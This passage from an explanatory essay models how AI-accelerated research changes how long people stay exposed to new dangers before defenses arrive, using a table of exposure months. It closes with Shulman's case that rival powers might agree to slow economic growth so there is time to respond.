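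Suppose a defense takes 12 months to design and another 12 to manufacture and distribute. If leaders see the danger six months before attackers can exploit it, roughly today's lag for cyber abilities, people are exposed for 18 months. If AI doubles the speed of research, design takes six months, but the head start shrinks to three. The table compares a world where manufacturing and distribution stay slow with one where they speed up too.

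| Speed of research | Months exposed, slow manufacturing | Months exposed, everything faster |
|---|---|---|
| today's | 18 | 18 |
| twice | 15 | 9 |
| four times | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| ten times | 12.6 | 1.8 |

Faster research shortens the exposure to each danger in both cases, which agrees with the single-planner models. But if research ran ten times as fast, dangers would also arrive ten times as often. A government that now faces one unsolved danger at a time would face about seven if manufacturing stayed slow, but still one if everything sped up. Robots that build factories quickly would therefore do more for safety than an equal gain in research alone.

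Governments can shorten the exposure by building general defenses before anyone identifies the danger, or they can try to slow the technology. Shulman suggests that even people who favor fast growth might prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month, to leave time to deal with such problems. He thinks rival powers could agree to this if the agreement eased their fear of falling behind militarily. Without an agreement, each would have a safety reason to keep going, because it would fear a rival that did not slow down.
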